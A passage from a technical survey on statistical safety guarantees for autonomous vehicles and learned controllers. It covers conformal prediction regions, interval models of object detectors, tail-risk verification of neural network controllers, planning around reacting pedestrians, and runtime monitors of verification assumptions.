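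Coverage close to 95% means that the method fails almost as often as it is allowed to. It does not show that the regions are as small as they could be, because in the three-pedestrian example the large and small circles both leave out exactly one person.

### Smaller regions and faster programs

Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, minimise the average radius directly. Their method, Optimal Selection Conformal Prediction, also splits the calibration data, and uses the first part to choose which trajectories the regions must contain. It needs one binary variable for each trajectory, whereas the exact 2024 program needs one for each step of each trajectory. Before solving, a program removes trajectories that are easy to decide. A trajectory whose errors are fairly small at every step can always be included, and one that is worse at every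 step than an already known solution can always be excluded. The method then uses the second part of the data to add the same amount to every radius, instead of multiplying the radii.

They prove that the chosen radii have the smallest possible average on the first part of the data. The final regions include the later correction, so the theorem does not show that they are the smallest for new trajectories. In the three-pedestrian example, the method would leave out Cara.

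Pang and Margellos ran tests on three simulated data sets and one real one, daily Covid-19 cases in regions of the United Kingdom. Each entry below is the average total size of the prediction regions at a 95% target, measured as area for the particles, volume for the drone and length for the Covid-19 cases.

| Data | Union bound | Weighted score (2024) | Optimal Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, low noise | 4.12 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
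| Particles, high noise | 8.41 | 6.41 | 5.60 |
| Drone | 14.95 | 11.91 | 11.22 |
| Covid-19 cases | 165.4 | 220.4 | 186.2 |

The union bound's small figure for Covid-19 is misleading because the method's coverage was only 92.8%. With 50 time steps, it would need 999 calibration series, but only 160 were available. Its regions were identical at targets of 85%, 90% and 95%, presumably because the code fell back on the largest available error.

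Optimal Selection's regions were 14% to 17% smaller than the 2024 method's, averaged over ten targets from 50% to 95%. The comparison on the particle data was not fully equal, because the 2024 program was too slow to run on half of the calibration data. Pang and Margellos gave it a tenth and their own method half. For the drone and Covid-19 data, both methods used half. The drone result at 95% is weak evidence by itself, because region sizes varied much more between random splits than between the two methods.

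The difference in computing time is much larger. At a 90% target, the 2024 program took about 20 minutes on average for the low-noise particles and more than two and a half hours for the high-noise ones, where some runs hit the time limit. Optimal Selection took less than 0.2 seconds for each. Both methods finished in under a second on the drone and Covid-19 data, but Optimal Selection was 14 times faster on the drone data and 22 times faster on the Covid-19 data.

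Problem size alone does not easily explain the difference between these times and the 0.2 seconds for pedestrians. The particle programs also used about 50 trajectories, with 25 steps instead of 20, and the drone program took 0.15 seconds with 100 trajectories. A likely reason is that some data sets make the choice of trajectories easier. The solver can quickly leave out a few trajectories if they are the worst at nearly every step, but it has to compare many combinations if different trajectories are the worst at different steps. An engineer may therefore not know in advance whether the program will take a fraction of a second or several hours.

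Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, also object that the complementarity program grows quickly with the number of samples. They replace it with a formula, so there is no optimisation problem to solve. On one part of the data, they compute the mean and spread of the errors at each step. The score is the largest error over the trajectory, measured from that mean in units of that spread. This produces ellipses that are wider in the directions where errors vary more. The method still requires separate calibration data and does not try to minimise the size of the regions.

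Other researchers have also used the weighted score. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses it to get tighter trajectory bounds than the union bound. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling*, Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues (2026) cite the 2024 paper for the best choice of scaling, but in their experiments they fit smooth curves to 1,000 training trajectories instead of solving that paper's optimization program.

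All of these methods leave gaps between time steps, when a pedestrian could step out of one circle and back into the next. Alvarez and colleagues close these gaps using a limit on the pedestrian's speed. If a pedestrian never moves faster than 2 metres per second and the time steps are an eighth of a second apart, then halfway between two steps the pedestrian is within 0.125 metres of both circles. The region for that moment is the overlap of the two circles after the radius of each has grown by 0.125 metres.

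When the speed limit is unknown, the engineer can estimate it from more frequently sampled trajectories, with an assumption about how much speed the samples miss. The chance that the estimate is too low counts towards the total failure probability. In a simulation with a 90% target, Alvarez and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of failure for the circles and another 5% for the speed limit. Average coverage was 95% because their speed estimates were always high enough and only the circles failed.

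## What the guarantees say about learned perception and learned controllers

A car's chance of hitting a pedestrian depends partly on its planner, which conformal prediction leaves out. A region that contains the pedestrian's whole path with probability 95% therefore does not determine that chance. Monotonic safety covers the whole closed loop, but only in a model with a hand-written controller and estimated detection probabilities. Neither method certifies a car whose controller is a neural network. Cleaveland and others have since worked on these gaps, in several cases without Lee.

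### Intervals for a learned detector

The 2022 braking model used one detection rate per 10-metre bin for each combination of recent outputs. Each rate is an average over the bin, estimated from a finite sample. If a detector finds the obstacle 90% of the time at 20 metres and 70% of the time at 30 metres, the model uses about 80% for the whole bin, which is too high for a car 29 metres away.

In their 2025 study of detector models, Cleaveland and colleagues replace each rate with an interval. The model checker then computes the lowest chance of safety over all schedulers and all values in the intervals. To build the intervals, they start with a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the average detection rate in each bin. This is a standard interval for proportions and tends to be wider than necessary. They apply the union bound across the bins so that all the intervals hold at once with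 the chosen overall confidence. For 95% overall confidence with 40 bins, each interval needs 99.875% confidence.

This accounts for the finite sample but not for the variation within a bin. To account for that variation, they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of distance, to all the data. They then measure how far the curve falls within each bin and extend the interval by that amount at both ends.

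One of their tests uses an artificial detector whose chance of detection at distance x is 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). Between 30 and 40 metres, the chance falls from 0.62 to 0.38. If the confidence interval for that bin were 0.48 to 0.52, extending it by the 0.24 difference on each side would give 0.24 to 0.76. The extended interval is about twice as wide as the true range because the method has to allow for an average at either end of that range. Narrower bins need less widening, but each contains less data, so the confidence intervals are wider.

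Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true chance of safety lies between the lowest and highest values computed from the model. The proof assumes that the true detection rate varies within each bin by no more than the fitted curve drops there. They report that the assumption largely held in their case studies and leave the theory for future work. A detector that suddenly gets worse at some distance could violate it, because the fitted curve would spread the change over several bins.

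They tested the method in CARLA with YOLO11, a newer detector. To collect data for the models, they drove towards a red Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, which gave 181,000 data points. They then ran the braking controller 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the measured chance of safety was 34% (95% confidence interval: 30% to 38%).

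The new method's range contained that whole interval at every bin width they tried, while models built on plain detection rates never contained the true value. Confidence intervals without the extra widening worked only for narrow bins. The logistic curve's own confidence intervals failed for narrow bins, which suggests that YOLO11's detection rate does not follow such a curve exactly.

A wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the true value, and in the test with the artificial detector, the ranges for wide bins were very conservative. Results from a car that crashes in two runs out of three also can't establish whether the ranges would be narrow enough to certify a safe car.

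Unlike the 2022 model, the 2025 model ignores the detector's previous outputs, so it leaves out the correlation between successive detections. Suppose a car has two chances to detect an obstacle, each with probability 0.5, and crashes only if it misses both. The chance of a crash is 25% if the misses are independent, but 50% if the same glare always causes both. The detection rate per frame is the same in both cases, so more data on that rate would not reveal the difference.

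Correlation also affects the confidence intervals, because the Clopper-Pearson method assumes independent data points. The 181,000 points come from only 500 drives, and a 5-metre bin contains roughly 4,300 of them, or about nine per drive. If all nine points from a drive always had the same outcome, the correct interval would be nearly three times as wide.

### Tail risk for neural network controllers

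Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), writing without Lee, study neural network controllers in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. They run the closed loop many times and record the margin by which each run satisfies a safety rule, such as a minimum distance from the walls. The risk score is this margin with its sign reversed, so a positive score means the run broke the rule.

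An average score could hide rare but serious failures, so they look at the worst runs. The value-at-risk at 90% is the score that 90% of runs do not exceed, and the conditional value-at-risk is the average score of the worst 10%. To get an upper bound on the true value-at-risk from N runs, with failure probability δ, they use a higher percentile of the sample. The increase is

√( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N ).

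With 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.016, so the 91.6th percentile of the sample is an upper bound on the true 90th percentile.

Their first example is a model racing car that steers through a corridor using 21 laser distance readings. They trained six controllers by reinforcement learning, with a sensor model that had only small random errors. They then ran each controller 50,000 times with that sensor model, with one in which five random beams fail, and with one that a neural network learned from a real car's readings. The table gives the value-at-risk.

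| Controller | Training sensor | Missing beams | Learned sensor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| 2 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 |

All six controllers looked safe with the training sensor but unsafe with the other two, where each broke the rule in more than 8% of runs. The training results were also a poor guide to which controller to choose. Controller 1 was narrowly the safest with the training sensor but the riskiest with the learned sensor model, while Controller 6 went from second riskiest to safest.

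Cleaveland and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the risk can rise when a controller moves to a different system. The bound depends on the distance between matching trajectories of the two systems. For Controller 6 with the learned sensor model, the bound on the conditional value-at-risk was 1.63, while the measured value was 0.10. Estimating the distance from data also requires runs of the new system, and they point out that an engineer could use those runs to measure the risk directly.

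Their second example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. They trained four controllers on a simplified model and then tested them in a detailed physics simulator. The results carried over better than for the car. The same controller was the riskiest in both the model and the simulator, and the other three kept a negative value-at-risk in the simulator. But the transfer bounds were positive for all four, so an engineer who relied on them would have rejected every controller. The simulator results come from 300 runs per controller, which is too few for the formula above because it would require the 106th percentile. Those values are best read as estimates instead of upper bounds.

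### Training a controller that can be verified

Risk verification tests a finished controller. The method in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, from February 2026, also trains the controller to be easier to verify. One network learns to predict the system's next state, and another learns how large the prediction errors are. Training rewards the controller for performing its task and penalizes it when a predicted state, plus or minus the expected error, could be unsafe.

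The weighted score from 2024 comes in after training. The researchers calibrate error bounds for whole trajectories on 1,000 examples, using either the union bound or the weighted score, for which they set aside 100 examples to choose the weights. For each of 2,000 new starting states, they predict the path and check that no region along it contains an unsafe state. With their settings, the guaranteed chance of safety is

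(share of starting states that pass − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95.

The 0.03 allows for sampling error, 0.9 is the coverage of the regions, and 0.95 is the confidence in the sample. Even if every starting state passes, the guarantee is only 83%.

On a task where a cart balances a pole, the guarantee remained high for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five earlier methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of them did about as well on drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to stay almost in place. With a simulated running robot, two earlier methods earned more reward but had weaker guarantees.

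In most tasks the weighted score gave about the same guarantee as the union bound, and in one drone task the union bound did better. The researchers explain that the error bounds were similar at every step, so the best weights were nearly equal.

The formula also assumes conditional coverage of 90% for every starting state, which conformal prediction does not guarantee. An engineer can avoid this assumption by subtracting the 10% chance of failure from the share of states that pass, instead of multiplying that share by 0.9. Leaving the other corrections aside, both calculations give about 87% if 97% of starting states pass. If half pass, subtracting gives 40% instead of 45%. A larger limitation is that the controller needs to know the system's exact state, so the guarantee covers a learned controller but not the learned perception that would normally supply its input.

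### Planning around pedestrians

A hand-written planner can use prediction regions directly. Lindemann and colleagues, whose 2022 paper calibrates a separate circle for each time step, put the circles into a model predictive controller. Lee is not an author of this paper either. Such a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then makes a new plan from the latest observations. For every pedestrian and every step of the plan, it has to satisfy

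distance from car to predicted position ≥ safety distance + C,

where C is the radius of the circle. As long as the pedestrian is inside the circle, the car is then at least the safety distance away.

Because the car replans at every step, the proof depends only on each next-step circle containing the pedestrian. The later circles affect the plan but not the guarantee. If the engineer calibrates each next-step circle at confidence 1 − δ/T, the car keeps its distance throughout a trip of T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

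The theorem assumes that the car's actions do not change how the pedestrians move, that the car moves exactly as its model predicts, and that the planner can always find a plan that satisfies the constraints. Such a plan may not exist in a crowd, where the circles can block every path.

In CARLA, Lindemann and colleagues drove a car through an intersection with four pedestrians. It came too close in one of 100 runs, well within the 5% target. This is evidence that the planner works well in that setting, but it does not confirm the theorem, because the planner did not meet the theorem's conditions. The model of the car did not match CARLA's physics, so they allowed the planner to relax the distance constraint. They also calibrated the circles for 30 steps although the trip took 60, and by the union bound this allows a failure rate of 10% instead of 5%. Finally, for each number of steps ahead,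 they used the smallest of the radii computed at different times in the trip.

### When pedestrians react to the car

The main objection to this approach is that pedestrians react to cars. If an engineer gives a car larger circles so that it drives more cautiously, people may step out in front of it more often. Exchangeability then fails, and the guarantee no longer applies. Recalibrating changes the circles again, which changes how the car drives and how people respond. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest making the circles large enough that the guarantee still holds for distributions close to the original one.

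Two papers from November 2025 address the circularity by updating the controller in rounds. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a radius large enough to be safe. In each round they run the current controller many times and use conformal prediction to calculate the radius q that would have been sufficient. They do not switch to q immediately, because a different radius means different driving and therefore different reactions. Instead they add a margin for the largest possible reaction. If r is the old radius and κ bounds how much the errors can grow per metre of change in the radius, the new radius r′ has to satisfy

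r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In their test with six small drones, the radius r started at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next radius r′ was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after a few more rounds the radius settled near 1 metre.

This method guarantees the chosen level of safety in every round, with 95% confidence in that round's calibration. Each round requires new runs, 200 for the drones and 1,000 in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The planner also fixes the whole trip in advance instead of replanning at each step.

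The hardest requirement to meet is a known limit on how strongly people react to the car, so that a small change in driving causes only a small change in a pedestrian's path. A pedestrian who crosses only if the car slows before a certain point may violate this requirement, because a slight change in braking can determine whether that person crosses.

In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' simulation with the car and the pedestrian, coverage stayed at or above the 90% target. When they recalibrated without the margin for reactions, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. In the drone test, every method they compared avoided all collisions, because the other drones had been trained to keep clear. The radius converged in that test even though their proof of convergence requires κ to be below one third.

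Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, do not use the margin. They calibrate, run the new controller, collect data on how the others respond, and repeat until the behaviour stops changing. The calibration data then match the behaviour the controller produces, so the regions are valid again. They prove that the process settles if each round's change is smaller than the last by at least a fixed proportion. For example, if an extra metre of radius changes the next calibrated radius by half a metre, the remaining gap halves each round. If it changes the next radius by more than a metre, the process may never settle.

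Binny and Dixit's method does not need a numerical limit on people's reactions, but its safety guarantee applies only once behaviour has settled. The first controller has no margin for prediction errors, so the car has the least protection in the earliest rounds. That is acceptable in a simulator but hard to justify on a street. Binny and Dixit report success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods in simulations with two and three agents.

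### Monitoring the assumptions

Ruchkin, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and Lee argued in a 2021 position paper that design-time guarantees rest on assumptions that can fail in use. They proposed monitors that estimate at run time how likely the assumptions are to hold.

The group developed this idea in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2022). Engineers specify which combination of assumptions is sufficient for safety. A separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and a formula combines the estimates. If safety requires two assumptions, with probabilities of 95% and 90%, both hold with probability at least 85%, whether or not they are independent. This figure is only as reliable as the monitors, which engineers also have to calibrate on data.

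*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) instead uses probabilistic model checking results while the system is running. The model checker computes the chance of safety from each state in advance, and the monitor averages these chances, weighted by how likely the system is to be in each state. In the four-state braking model, a car that is Near with probability 95% and Too late with probability 5% has a 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% chance of stopping safely. This is fast enough to use on the road, but the monitor needs accurate probabilities for the car's current state, and in a car with learned perception those come from the perception system.
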